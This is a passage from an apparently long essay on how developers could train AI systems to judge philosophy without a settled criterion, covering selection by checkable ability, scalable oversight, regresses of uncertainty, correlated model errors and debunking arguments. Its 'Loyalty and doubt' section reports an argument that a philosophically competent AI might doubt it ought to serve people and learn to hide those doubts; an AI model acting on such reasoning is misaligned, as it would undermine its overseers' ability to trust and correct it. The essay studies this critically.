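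This plan is methodist about philosophy, because the rules come before any philosophical verdict and the developer accepts what follows from them. Chisholm complained that methodists choose their rules arbitrarily, but here the developer chooses them using verdicts on checkable questions, which makes the plan particularist about science.

How much it achieves depends on how closely the two abilities go together. Suppose both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) among the systems that developers might build. Let *C* be a system's ability on checkable questions and *P* its ability in philosophy, each measured in standard deviations from the average. If the correlation between them is *ρ*, then

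*P* = *ρC* + √(1 − *ρ*²) × *E*,

where *E* is everything that affects philosophical ability but has nothing to do with *C*. Choosing a system for its *C* gives no information about *E*, so *E* will be zero on average. The expected value of *P* is therefore *ρ* times the *C* of the chosen system.

Of ten systems, the one that scores highest on checkable questions will on average score about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on them. If *ρ* is 0.5, its expected advantage in philosophy is half of that, or 0.77. This would be worth having, although there is still about a one-in-five chance that the chosen system is worse at philosophy than the average candidate. Building 100 systems instead of ten would raise the expected advantage to about 1.25. If *ρ* is zero, the expected advantage is zero however many systems are built.

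A developer would need an answer key to measure *ρ*, because it depends on how good each system actually is at philosophy. The developer could instead measure the correlation with graders' scores, and Cooper and colleagues' ranking of models suggests that this correlation would be positive. But they compared models of very different sizes and ages. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but the correlation largely disappears among children of the same age. Shulman's plan compares systems that are all highly capable and differ in how they reason. The correlation among those systems could be much weaker than the correlation between general ability and judging critiques.

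Skill on checkable questions could even be negatively correlated with skill in philosophy. A system that believed only what public observation can confirm might do very well in physics but deny that other people are conscious. Bentham's Bulldog recognises a milder version of this worry, that good reasoning about checkable questions may mostly consist of fitting simple theories to data, while philosophy may also require the right starting intuitions.

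The plan also can't choose between systems that differ only on questions whose answers can't be checked. If one system follows dominance and the other the average-return rule, but they give identical answers in every checkable subject, their records give no reason to prefer either. Meta-induction has the same limit, because its guarantee covers only questions on which losses are observed. The essay suggests combining the views of several of the best systems, which protects against one system's oddities but not against an error that success in science encourages in all of them.

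### Whether philosophy is an exception

Wei Dai doubts that methods that work in science will carry over to philosophy. He argues that people understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does, and that the two proceed quite differently, at least on the surface. He would therefore find it suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. Mathematics has axiomatic set theory, and science has prediction from the universal prior. Dai considers these far from perfect, but he knows of nothing comparable for philosophy.

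Dai also notes that many cryptographers are highly intelligent and careful, because their work requires it, but he thinks most of them aren't particularly good philosophers. This suggests that the correlation in Shulman's plan is low, though the evidence depends on Dai's own judgment of who is good at philosophy.

Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, so theoretical physics may have more in common with some philosophy than with experimental physics. He argues mostly by rejecting supposed differences, such as the claim that philosophy is about words or concepts. In each case, he argues that the difference is insubstantial or that it misdescribes either philosophy or the other sciences.

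Williamson may be right about all this, but that doesn't help the developer much. Kidney medicine and topology are both sciences, but nobody uses a topology exam to choose a kidney specialist. Training depends more on feedback than on how people classify subjects. A system that concludes that 2 + 2 = 5 will soon have trouble building things, but it may adopt a terrible moral theory and still build them well.

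A better argument for some carry-over is that philosophers already borrow tools from subjects with feedback. The Dutch book argument, for example, comes from gambling. It shows that someone whose probabilities don't fit together may accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and philosophers use it to defend rules of rational belief. A model that had learned from gambling, engineering and law would have many such tools. But it would still have to judge when each one applies, and the further a question is from betting, the less experience there is to show that the gambler's rule still works. One-boxers and two-boxers can both understand the mathematics of betting perfectly and still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

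### Working without a settled metaphilosophy

Carlsmith proposes measures that draw on both plans without depending entirely on either. Besides collecting good examples of philosophy, he would train related abilities, including mathematical logic, the analytic reasoning that lawyers use, the calibration of good forecasters, and the sensitivity to language found in literature. He would have the best available human judges assess reasoning they couldn't have produced themselves. He would then try to go beyond human judgment with scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate work too difficult for them to evaluate alone. In one version, two models argue opposite sides and a person decides which has the better case.

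Carlsmith would also study how models extend what they have learned to new cases, and use transparency tools to examine how a model reached an answer. In Newcomb's problem, such tools might show that a model recommended taking both boxes because of a hint in the user's message, and never considered whether the choice could affect what the boxes contain. The developer could then mark the answer down without deciding how many boxes to take. He would also use AI systems to help with all of this work, starting with experimental safety research, where results are easier to check.

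Carlsmith denies that developers must first solve philosophy, or even "meta-solve" it, that is, be confident about what procedure would eventually produce the solutions. He thinks people need to take "the next few steps well" without knowing where the path leads, and that humanity has always been in this position.

He gives several reasons why this may be enough. Rough concepts can work if they are used in moderation. A system that checks its behaviour against an ordinary idea of honesty is less likely to reach cases where the idea fails than one that tries to be as honest as possible, since the second will seek out strange cases. Many borderline questions also matter less because they are borderline. Someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive. Developers can also start by building systems that don't go rogue and that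 do useful work without subtle philosophy, then use those systems to help with the subtle questions.

This is a strong reply to anyone who says that nothing should happen until philosophers agree on a method. A developer can release a model that explains both sides of Newcomb's problem and leave the choice for later, as long as nobody relies on the model in a situation like Newcomb's before then. But postponing a question helps only if people will be better able to answer it later. On Carlsmith's plan, they will rely on AI systems they have graded themselves, so he still needs the first few rungs of the ladder to hold.

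He makes an exception for manipulation. The systems that help people with later philosophical work will already be able to influence what those people think, so the systems need a good enough understanding of manipulation before that work begins. Their developers will have to grade the systems' judgments about manipulation with the graders they have now.

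## Uncertainty over metaphilosophies and the return of the regress

Developers who have to use current graders can at least avoid relying on a single idea of good philosophy. They could give a system credences (degrees of confidence that add up to 1) in several metaphilosophies, along with a rule for combining the resulting verdicts. For example, an essay on Newcomb's problem might score 0.8 out of 1 under a metaphilosophy based on intuitions about cases, but 0.2 under one based only on general theories. If the system has a credence of 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second, it could take the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

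Philosophers worked out this approach for uncertainty about ethics and rational choice. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend it in their 2020 book on moral uncertainty. They recommend choosing the option with the highest average score, weighted by credence in each theory, when moral theories score options on a common scale, and using a kind of vote when the theories only rank options. In a student thesis, van Capelleveen lists more than a dozen writers who think such uncertainty should count in decisions, including Robert Nozick, who suggested in 1993 that people facing Newcomb's problem should give some weight to both lines of reasoning.

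Weighting both rules by credence can lead a developer to choose an option they are nearly certain is a mistake. Suppose a developer is 99 percent confident in dominance and 1 percent confident in the average-return rule. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under dominance, while taking one box is better by $979,000 under the average-return rule. Multiplied by the credences, that is $990 in favour of two boxes and $9,790 in favour of one, so the developer should take one box.

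Under a different combining rule, the developer follows the most probable theory, which means taking both boxes. Another rule rescales each theory's scores so that its best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0, and taking both boxes again scores higher, by 0.99 to 0.01.

### The combining rule needs a rule

The developer could give credences to the combining rules too, but would then need a further rule to combine their results, and people will disagree about that rule too. This is the regress from Agrippa's modes again, with credences in place of reasons. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that designers face it whenever they try to avoid arbitrary choices about disputed moral decisions. She finds the existing proposals for where to stop either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement.

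The regress can arise without a disagreement. *A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026) considers an agent that repairs its own failures. The agent has to assess its performance, but it can fail at the assessment, so it also has to assess its assessments, and so on. Feedback from the environment might stop the regress, but there is very little such feedback on essays about free will.

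The developer also cannot wait until the regress is resolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can suspend judgment about a claim, but not about an action. A doctor who keeps investigating instead of operating has in effect decided not to operate. Giving the one-box and two-box essays equal marks in the meantime would also be a decision.

Some philosophers stop the regress early. Brian Weatherson denies that there is any right way to respond to uncertainty about what one ought to do. Christian Tarsney argues that a decision is justified if the person is, in some sense, trying their best to do the right thing. This seems reasonable for someone who has to decide soon, but it could justify both a developer who trains a one-boxer and a colleague who trains a two-boxer, since both may be trying their best. Andrew Sepielli hoped in 2014 that each step up to a higher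 rule would permanently eliminate at least one option, so that a finite number of steps would leave only one.

### Deciding how to decide

Economists face a similar regress when they model people for whom thinking takes effort. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) gives the example of someone who can take $100 or a gamble that pays $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime. They have all the information they need to work out whether the number is prime, but doing so takes effort. Deciding whether the calculation is worth doing also takes thought, as does choosing a method or deciding whether to buy a book about methods.

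Lipman describes this person with a series of models. Each new model adds the ways of resolving the uncertainty in the previous one, along with the person's uncertainty about those ways. He proves that the series eventually reaches a fixed point, a model that another round of additions would leave unchanged.

The usual infinite sequence of levels 1, 2, 3 and so on generally isn't long enough to reach the point where the series stops growing. A person might use a calculation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end. This procedure belongs to none of the numbered levels, so the model has to continue past all of them. Mathematicians have a way of counting beyond infinity, and Lipman shows that a long enough series always stops growing. The economist, not the person, has to go through these levels to describe the person's options completely, and then assumes that the person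 chooses whatever seems best.

This shows that we can consistently describe a limited reasoner as choosing the best method it can see, but not that the method is good. Lipman takes the reasoner's perceptions as given and accepts that they may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". The proof also doesn't give a way to construct the fixed point, and no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. A developer who built such a reasoner would know that it follows whichever method seems best to it, but most people who reason badly do the same.

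In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin asks what makes it rational to stop deliberating at some finite point, as people do every day. Lin answers, roughly, that they may stop once further thought no longer looks clearly better than acting. This is good advice about when to stop thinking, but a one-boxer and a two-boxer could both follow it and reach opposite answers.

### When the levels converge

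The economist Philip Trammell proved in 2019 that uncertainty at every level can still lead to a definite answer. Return to the essay that one metaphilosophy scores 0.8 and the other 0.2. Suppose there are two combining rules. Rule A gives 0.6 of the weight to the first score and 0.4 to the second, while rule B does the reverse. The developer doesn't know which is right, so the two rules are applied again to their own results, and again after that:

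| Level | Rule A | Rule B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.5024 | 0.4976 | 0.0048 |

Each level multiplies the gap by 0.2, the difference between 0.6 and 0.4. After ten levels the gap is less than a ten-millionth. If the final score has to lie between the two scores at every level, it must be 0.5, even though the developer never found out which rule was right.

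Trammell's theorem requires a finite number of rules that each give a verdict in every case. Small changes in the scores must change a rule's verdict only slightly, and the same rule must be right at every level. Whenever the scores at a level differ, the final score must be strictly between the lowest and the highest. If the right rule can vary from level to level, or a rule's verdicts can jump, the gap between the highest and lowest scores may stop shrinking before it closes. In that case Trammell continues past the numbered levels, as Lipman does, and the gap closes there.

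If the two rules are instead "take the higher score" and "take the lower score", they give 0.8 and 0.2 at level 1 and every level above it, so the gap never closes. Trammell calls rules like these stubborn, because they don't compromise between the scores they receive.

A single stubborn rule can even take over. Suppose the developer has a credence of 0.99 in averaging and 0.01 in taking the lower score, and starts with equal credence in the two metaphilosophies. At level 1, averaging gives 0.5 and the stubborn rule gives 0.2. From then on, the averaging rule has to include the stubborn rule's 0.2 with a weight of 0.01, so the gap shrinks by 1 percent at each level. It halves after about 69 levels, and the final score is 0.2. A 1 percent credence in extreme pessimism has therefore determined the answer. Trammell finds this deeply counterintuitive, but doesn't feel able to rule out stubborn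 rules completely. (The gap would still close if enough of the levels contained only rules that compromise.)

Sepielli's hope that options would drop out one by one also fails in some cases. An example of Trammell's can be applied to two essays. Every metaphilosophy gives essay X a score of 1/3. Essay Y gets 1 from one metaphilosophy and 0 from another, with equal credence in each. One combining rule takes the average, and the other takes the midpoint between the average and the lowest score. Applied repeatedly, with equal credence in each rule, they give Y scores of 1/2 and 1/4, then 3/8 and 5/16, then 11/32 and 21/64. At every finite level, one rule puts Y above X and the other puts it below. Both scores approach 1/3, however, so the essays are tied. A short proof reveals the tie, but a system that worked through any fixed number of levels would miss it.

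### What convergence takes for granted

Trammell's result refutes the claim that uncertainty at every level must leave people without guidance. This matters because many philosophers had concluded from the regress that the whole approach was pointless. But the result doesn't mean that an essay with a final score of 0.5 is halfway between good and bad philosophy.

The limit depends on which rules the developer includes. If the rules use weights of 0.9/0.1 and 0.6/0.4, the same starting scores approach about 0.71. The limit also depends on the list of metaphilosophies, since leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a credence of zero. If the two on the list score a terrible essay 0.8 and 0.7, any compromise between them will be at least 0.7. Changing the starting credences can also change the limit, as it does when the rules average by credence.

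The scores also need a common scale. MacAskill constructed an example in which the process goes wrong without one. We can again use two essays:

1. The developer has a credence of 18/23 in a metaphilosophy that puts essay Y ahead by 1 point, and 5/23 in one that puts essay X ahead by 4 points.
2. The developer has a credence of 18/23 in averaging these leads. This puts X ahead by 2/23, because 4 × 5/23 is more than 1 × 18/23.
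3. The developer has a credence of 5/23 in averaging the square roots of the leads, which gives large leads less influence. This puts Y ahead by 8/23.
4. If the units are arbitrary, the developer can multiply both results by 23/2. Now X is ahead by 1 with credence 18/23, and Y is ahead by 4 with credence 5/23.

This is the starting position with the essays swapped. The next level swaps them back, and the process never settles.

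Trammell replies that the developer can't change the units between levels, because the scores at every level are claims about the same final score. He also rejects the square-root rule, because its result can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Both replies are reasonable if a common scale exists. In Newcomb's problem, though, a 1 percent credence in the average-return rule was enough to favor taking one box when the scale was dollars, but not when each theory's scores ran from 0 to 1. The developer has to choose the scale before the levels can start to converge.

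### Rules that recommend their rivals

A system's uncertainty about its combining rule might make its advice inconsistent. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, considers conciliatory views, on which people should move towards the opinion of a trusted adviser who has the same evidence but disagrees with them. On one such view, people should split the difference, so a developer who gives two-boxing a probability of 0.9 should move to 0.6 if a trusted colleague gives it 0.3.

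Now suppose the colleague also rejects splitting the difference and thinks people should stand firm. If the developer was certain of the rule and the colleague was certain it was false, splitting the difference on *this* question reduces the developer's credence in the rule to 0.5. The developer is then undecided between moving to 0.6 and staying at 0.9, and should presumably end up in between, perhaps at 0.75. The rule therefore gives 0.6 when applied directly, but perhaps 0.75 when applied first to the disagreement about the rule itself.

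Elga concludes that people can't coherently conciliate about everything. He defends views that recommend giving ground on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. This exception can look like special pleading, but Elga argues that any basic method has to favour itself over its competitors to be consistent. He imagines a consumer magazine that has rated itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years running, and a reader who complains that it should judge itself as rigorously as it judges toasters. But if a magazine recommends one toaster and also tells readers to trust a rival that recommends another, they can't follow both pieces of advice.

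Critics object that supporters argue for these views at length, as people do for other disputed claims, so it's unclear why these views alone should be exempt from disagreement. The same exemption would also protect terrible methods, such as "Believe whatever the tarot cards say, except about whether to trust tarot cards."

Still, Elga's argument suggests that a system can't be open to revising everything at once by a rule that is itself open to revision in the same way. Trammell's levels have an exemption too, since he doesn't assign a credence to the requirement that the final score lie strictly between the others. In an online discussion of an AI design that simulates how a person's brain would continue in particular circumstances, Ku similarly points out that we can ask whether a higher-order criterion is rational only by using another criterion, unless the first applies to itself.

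### Where training fixes the criterion

The most direct way to put this uncertainty into training is to use several graders and weight their marks. Suppose a one-boxing grader and a two-boxing grader mark three essays:

| Essay | One-boxing grader | Two-boxing grader | Equal weights | Weights 0.6 / 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Take both boxes | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
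| Both arguments, no verdict | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, training favours the essay without a verdict. If the one-boxing grader's weight rises to 0.6, training favours the one-box essay. A developer who is 60 percent confident in one-boxing will therefore tend, over time, to get a plain one-boxer rather than a model that is 60 percent confident.

Taking the lower of the two marks instead of the average would favour the essay that gives no verdict, whatever the weights. The graders' marking habits also matter: a grader who marks everything between 0.4 and 0.6 will have less influence than one who uses the whole range. The criterion therefore lies in the choice of graders, weights and scale, and in the decision to average. Setting the weights by the graders' past success would remove one of these choices, but only if the developer could observe which grader had been right.

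A developer could instead have the system calculate posteriors, the probabilities of rival theories given the evidence. It isn't obvious what counts as evidence for a theory of rational choice, but people's intuitions are a natural candidate. Dominance conflicts with the intuition that one should take one box, and the average-return rule conflicts with the intuition that one should leave the alarm off.

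Suppose the developer thinks that intuitions about boxes are wrong 20 percent of the time and intuitions about alarms 10 percent of the time. The probability of having both intuitions is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if dominance is correct, and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if the average-return rule is. Starting from even odds, the system will favour dominance by 9 to 4. If the two error rates are swapped, it will favour the average-return rule by 9 to 4. If both rates are 50 percent, the odds stay even. The error rates therefore serve as the criterion, and nobody can measure them without knowing which theory is correct.

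### A predictor that records who said what

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that could avoid endorsing contested claims. They worry that current training methods can give AI systems hidden goals, because the systems learn to imitate people and to produce answers people like. Their predictor would estimate how probable statements are, and training would never reward it for the effects of its predictions.

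Before training, a separate process sorts the data. Most text enters as a record that someone claimed something, along with details such as the author and date. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements enter as facts. The predictor can also consider a hypothesis whose truth nobody has established, and estimate its probability from all these records. (Bengio and colleagues set out what the sorting process must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.)

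This has a clear advantage for philosophy. The predictor could report that 73 percent of specialists in decision theory favour taking both boxes, and it would be under no pressure to agree with them or with the user. Anyone could also check such reports against the survey.

But if a user asks whether taking both boxes is rational, the predictor needs an assumption about how specialists' claims relate to the truth. Of the 48 specialists in the survey, about 35 favoured two boxes and 10 favoured one. If they answered independently and each had a 60 percent chance of being right, the survey would change even odds to about 25,000 to 1 for two boxes, whereas a 40 percent chance would make them about 25,000 to 1 for one box.

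The predictor can't learn from the survey which of these reliabilities to use. Each specialist has a 60 percent chance of saying "two boxes" if two boxes is correct and specialists are right 60 percent of the time, but also if one box is correct and they are right only 40 percent of the time. The two hypotheses predict the same answers, so their relative probability stays at its prior value however many specialists the developer surveys. If the specialists were chemists, the predictor could learn how reliable they are by comparing their claims with measurements.

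Bengio and colleagues say that the predictor's answers depend on its prior, its class of models and its data, and that any of these can cause errors. They call a predictor honest if it is calibrated and doesn't adjust its answers to influence people, even if it is sometimes wrong. Their proposal is mainly about safety, so leaving Newcomb's problem unsolved isn't a failure. But a developer should recognize that the predictor relies on philosophical assumptions even though it has no goals. The safety check relies on some too, because it withholds a prediction if releasing it seems too likely to cause certain harms, and somebody has to specify those harms.

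The proposal also assumes that every statement the predictor considers is either true or false, but "It is rational to take both boxes" may be neither.

### Uncertain or undecided

In a reply to Wei Dai, one online commenter suggested that Dai may overestimate how hard it is to understand philosophy because he sometimes mistakes indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning for uncertainty about a problem that has an objective solution. Someone torn between a beach holiday and a walking holiday, for example, is undecided, and it would be odd for them to say they are 60 percent confident that the beach is correct. Indecision and uncertainty can feel the same, but someone who is uncertain should look for evidence or hedge, while someone who is undecided has to choose.

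The commenter's example is a disagreement between philosophers who rely on the idea of objective reasons and philosophers who find that idea hopelessly obscure. He compares them to people playing different games, and thinks that anyone torn between the two approaches must simply pick one. If he is right, a credence of 0.6 in one way of reasoning isn't the probability of anything, so the regress of credences never starts.

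This is plausible for some questions. Two people may agree on everything that happens in a teletransporter and disagree only about whether to call whoever steps out the same person. But philosophers who believe in objective reasons think there is a fact about which side is right, so describing their dispute as a choice between games assumes they are wrong. One-boxers and two-boxers could make the same complaint. A developer who isn't sure whether there is a fact to discover could assign credences to both possibilities, but would then need a rule for combining "find the answer" with "choose an answer", and justifying that rule would restart the regress.

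The distinction does affect what a developer should do about disagreement. In *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, Robinson distinguishes epistemic solutions, which aim at the truth, from political ones. If a question has no true answer, only a political solution makes sense, such as a fair procedure or an answer everyone can live with, but a fair procedure may miss the truth if there is one. Robinson argues it's unclear which kind of solution moral disagreement calls for. People can defend either kind by appealing to justice, safety or predictability, so a designer who picks one takes a moral risk.

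The commenter who raised the distinction was optimistic about letting AI safety researchers label the training data, because the prominent ones he had in mind mostly reason about philosophy as he does. Their labels would probably produce a model whose philosophy he liked. Someone who believes in objective reasons could make the same case for a different group of labellers.

Another online writer thinks designers should admit that they are making an arbitrary choice and give the psychological reason for it, instead of refusing to make arbitrary choices. This seems right when a developer is undecided rather than uncertain, since users can then see that the company chose its answer and didn't discover it. A developer can get some idea of which they are by asking what would change their mind. If they can name an argument or finding that would, they are probably uncertain. Many people on both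 sides of Newcomb's problem have heard all the familiar arguments and can't name a new one that would move them. That could mean there is nothing left to find out, but it is also what we would expect if one side were right and the other were stubborn.

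## Whether the problem is harder for machines than for people

Stubborn one-boxers usually found one-boxing attractive when they heard about Newcomb's problem, without deciding to. But a developer can influence how the problem will strike a model. This is one of several reasons to suspect that the problem of the criterion is harder for machines than for people.

### Chosen starting points

A particularist who starts from "I have a hand" can add that nobody can stop believing it. A developer can't say the same about a model's starting judgments, because training could have given it different ones. If a developer trains a model to two-box in Newcomb's problem and it then reports that two-boxing seems right, the report shows only that the training worked.

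The natural reply is that models inherit their judgments from human text, much as children pick up theirs from the people around them. *Can Machines Philosophize?* gives this some support. A language model impersonated each of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and answered a questionnaire of 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist". Its average answers differed from the humans' by a few percent, though they were more coherent and leaned slightly less towards the view that science describes the world as it is. But the model had instructions reflecting each person's background and beliefs, and a model can impersonate a physicist without sharing the physicist's views.

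Later training can also change what a model inherits. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a survey that measures how good, safe, enticing and alive people find the world. The models scored below the average for 5,171 human adults on all four scales. To find out why, they compared one older model, Llama 3.1 70B, before and after the training that follows text prediction. Before this training, it scored within the human range on three scales and just below it on "enticing". Afterwards, its scores for "good", "safe" and "alive" were significantly lower. One pair of models can't establish a general rule, but here the model seems to have learned a roughly human outlook from text, which the developer's training then made bleaker, presumably unintentionally.

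Parents also pass on attitudes without meaning to, but a developer has more control because they can filter what a model reads. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* predicts that developers will filter by their own taste in philosophy if nobody understands philosophy well enough in time. A commenter points out how much tastes differ. Analytic philosophers, who prize explicit argument, and phenomenologists, who study the structure of experience, may each say that the other's work isn't philosophy. People raised in one tradition can still meet someone from the other, but a developer could remove one tradition from everything a model reads.

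### Judgments with a suspicious origin

Inheriting human judgments is reassuring only if those judgments are worth having. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask the reader to imagine learning that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It shaped our values by favouring those that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were correct. Some versions of the argument target particular values, such as egoism or retribution, and others target all of morality.

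These arguments are very controversial, partly because critics think they would also undermine beliefs that nobody should give up. But suppose one of them works, and people would hold a certain moral judgment with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true. If a model adopts the human view 95 percent of the time and the opposite view otherwise, it will hold the judgment with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, whether or not the judgment is true. Copying human views can't make the model's judgment depend on the truth, and neither can adding more text by people with the same evolutionary history.

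Bentham's Bulldog suggests a way for machines to avoid the problem. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced philosophical ability as a by-product, whereas developers can aim directly at good philosophy. Advanced systems might also lack some human biases, such as our tendency to neglect the size of a problem because we can't picture it. This could work where developers can recognise a bias without relying on the judgments in dispute. For example, they can use arithmetic to show that someone has ignored the difference between a thousand deaths and a million. But if a debunking argument undermines every value judgment, it also undermines developers' judgments about which moral reasoning to reward. Dale and Saad similarly argue that choosing to tell an AI to follow whatever moral theory is true also depends on a value judgment.

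Training can also add a defect of its own because, like evolution, it can instil beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth. Dale and Saad expect that systems that respond to debunking arguments will question attempts to align them with human values, since they would know that people helped to choose their values and that people often influence others in ways unrelated to truth. But a developer, unlike evolution, can at least try to instil true beliefs, so training could also correct existing errors. Whether it does depends on how good the developer's judgment is.

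Hiding debunking arguments from a capable system might backfire. If it noticed they were missing, it could infer that people had hidden them because they justified changing its values. Training it to accept only good debunking arguments is also hard, since experts disagree about which ones are good. A system might also overgeneralize. If it learned to reject prejudice against other species because it stems from tribalism, it might reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. Dale and Saad would rather have systems change their values too little than too much, because they argue that the wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while the right response can't fix a system that is already dangerous.

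The origin of our values matters less if moral truths depend on human attitudes, as rules of etiquette do. A machine that copied those attitudes would then have learned roughly the right thing, which is part of the appeal of Carlsmith's human-like philosophy. But this view of moral truth is itself a philosophical judgment, and Dale and Saad note that a debunker can attack it too.

### When agreement is weak evidence

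People often trust a conclusion more when many others reach it separately. A thousand copies of a model that makes the same mistakes every time provide only one opinion. More generally, if *n* judges have errors of the same typical size, and every pair's errors have correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With *r* = 0.2, a hundred judges are worth about 4.8 independent ones. With *r* = 0.77 they are worth about 1.3, and with *r* = 1 they are worth exactly one.

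*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions, and cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the models act as a single oracle with some noise. But he defines error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and because the outcome is the same for every forecaster, it makes their errors correlate. If half the questions resolved as yes, two forecasters who independently picked a random number between 0 and 1 for each question would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The 0.77 correlation is therefore poor evidence that the models share misconceptions.

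Multiple-choice tests give better evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

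People fall for tempting wrong answers too, so these results don't show that models are unusually bad in this respect. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also surveyed their eight models on 119 positions about reality, knowledge, human nature and values, and the models agreed on about half. The researchers warn that the models aren't independent, because they share training data and methods. Philosophy has no answer key, so we can't tell which points of agreement are shared insights and which are shared errors.

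An obvious reply is to build more varied systems. Dale and Saad propose a "parliament" of AI systems that differ in their design or training and can act only when most or all of them agree. In their example, one version of GPT-4 is utilitarian, another treats some acts as wrong whatever their results, and a third defends common sense. If each has a 10 percent chance of approving a terrible act and their failures are independent, all three will approve it 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for three copies that always vote alike.

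This is a real advantage when doing nothing is safe, as Dale and Saad recognise. It helps less with Newcomb's problem, where doing nothing means leaving both boxes behind. A developer also has to find out whether the systems differ in the right way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sensibly measures shared failure by taking the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculating how often both gave the same wrong answer. In philosophy, a developer can vary the designs and the data but can't calculate this score, which requires knowing which answers are wrong, so they can't tell whether the mistakes vary too.

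### Correcting a standard in time

People have had centuries to reject some of their traditions' worst judgments, such as Aristotle's view that some people are slaves by nature, but a developer has to approve a standard before releasing a model. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares AI doing philosophy with image generators that drew hands with six fingers. Anybody could recognise a bad hand, so developers could quickly see whether a fix had worked. Bad philosophy is harder to spot, and the author worries that people would trust a model that only seemed to have improved.

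The reply is that approval can be provisional. A company can retrain a model, and until then it can limit what the model does without human consent. Dale and Saad compare our civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can make some mistakes but must avoid those that would ruin everything and eventually overcome the rest. This is a good answer where people can undo a model's decisions. Retraining can also replace a standard much faster than people can reform a tradition. But it spreads new mistakes just as quickly, and someone has to judge whether a change is a correction or a mistake.

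The people who make that judgment may have learned some of their views from the model. Spiro looked for such influence among human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Their forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but movement towards the actual outcomes explained the shift. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study had about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Also, unlike forecasters, philosophers who absorbed a model's opinion on free will would not later find out whether it was right.

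### Loyalty and doubt

One online writer describes a conflict between aligning an AI system, in the sense of training it to serve human values or intentions, and making it good at philosophy:

(1) Nobody has settled what values are, or whether any are objectively correct, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about this.

On some plausible views, an AI system should not always serve people. There might be objective moral truths that conflict with what people want, or the system's real values might be those it would reach in its own reflective equilibrium.

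(3) So a philosophically competent system can't be certain that it ought to serve people.

(4) Training it for loyalty discourages behaviour that results from this doubt, and may therefore suppress the reasoning behind it.

A model might respond by denying that there are objective values, since that view is the easiest to reconcile with loyalty. It might instead claim to be uncertain about values in general but never question its own, or it might learn to hide its doubts. The writer had only recently thought of the argument and was unsure how much weight to give it.

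Steps (1) to (3) are plausible, but (4) is less certain. People can doubt that they have a moral duty to keep promises and still keep them, so a developer might be able to reward reliable behaviour without changing a model's beliefs. But the writer assumes that a system's philosophical beliefs can influence what it does. If so, training its behaviour may well affect those beliefs. Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite evidence that safety training made three open models less inclined to attribute consciousness to themselves and to other beings. Even if the models should be less inclined to attribute consciousness to themselves, the effect on their views about other beings is worrying.

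Some tests could make the conflict worse. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) uses philosophical pressure as an attack that exposes failures of alignment. On a test like this, changing one's mind can count as a fault, which is sensible when the argument is a trick. But a developer who used such scores in training could teach a model to resist good arguments too, unless the graders could tell good arguments from tricks.

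A commenter on the essay suggested giving the conflicting jobs to different systems. Some would do philosophical research without applying it to themselves, others would plan on behalf of people, and others would only follow instructions. The research systems could then follow an argument without having to be loyal to anyone. But people would still decide which findings to use, and might be tempted to reject a finding that other systems should be less loyal.

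*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that aligned models should represent uncertainty, point out trade-offs and invite reflection. This would reduce the reward for false certainty, though a model can learn to sound uncertain as easily as it can learn to sound sure. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the opposite pressure. When models disagreed about how to apply written rules, researchers proposed refining the rules or restricting how models interpret them, but the paper argues that such disagreement can reflect several defensible moral positions. A developer who accepts this still has to decide which disagreements reflect defensible positions and which are mistakes.

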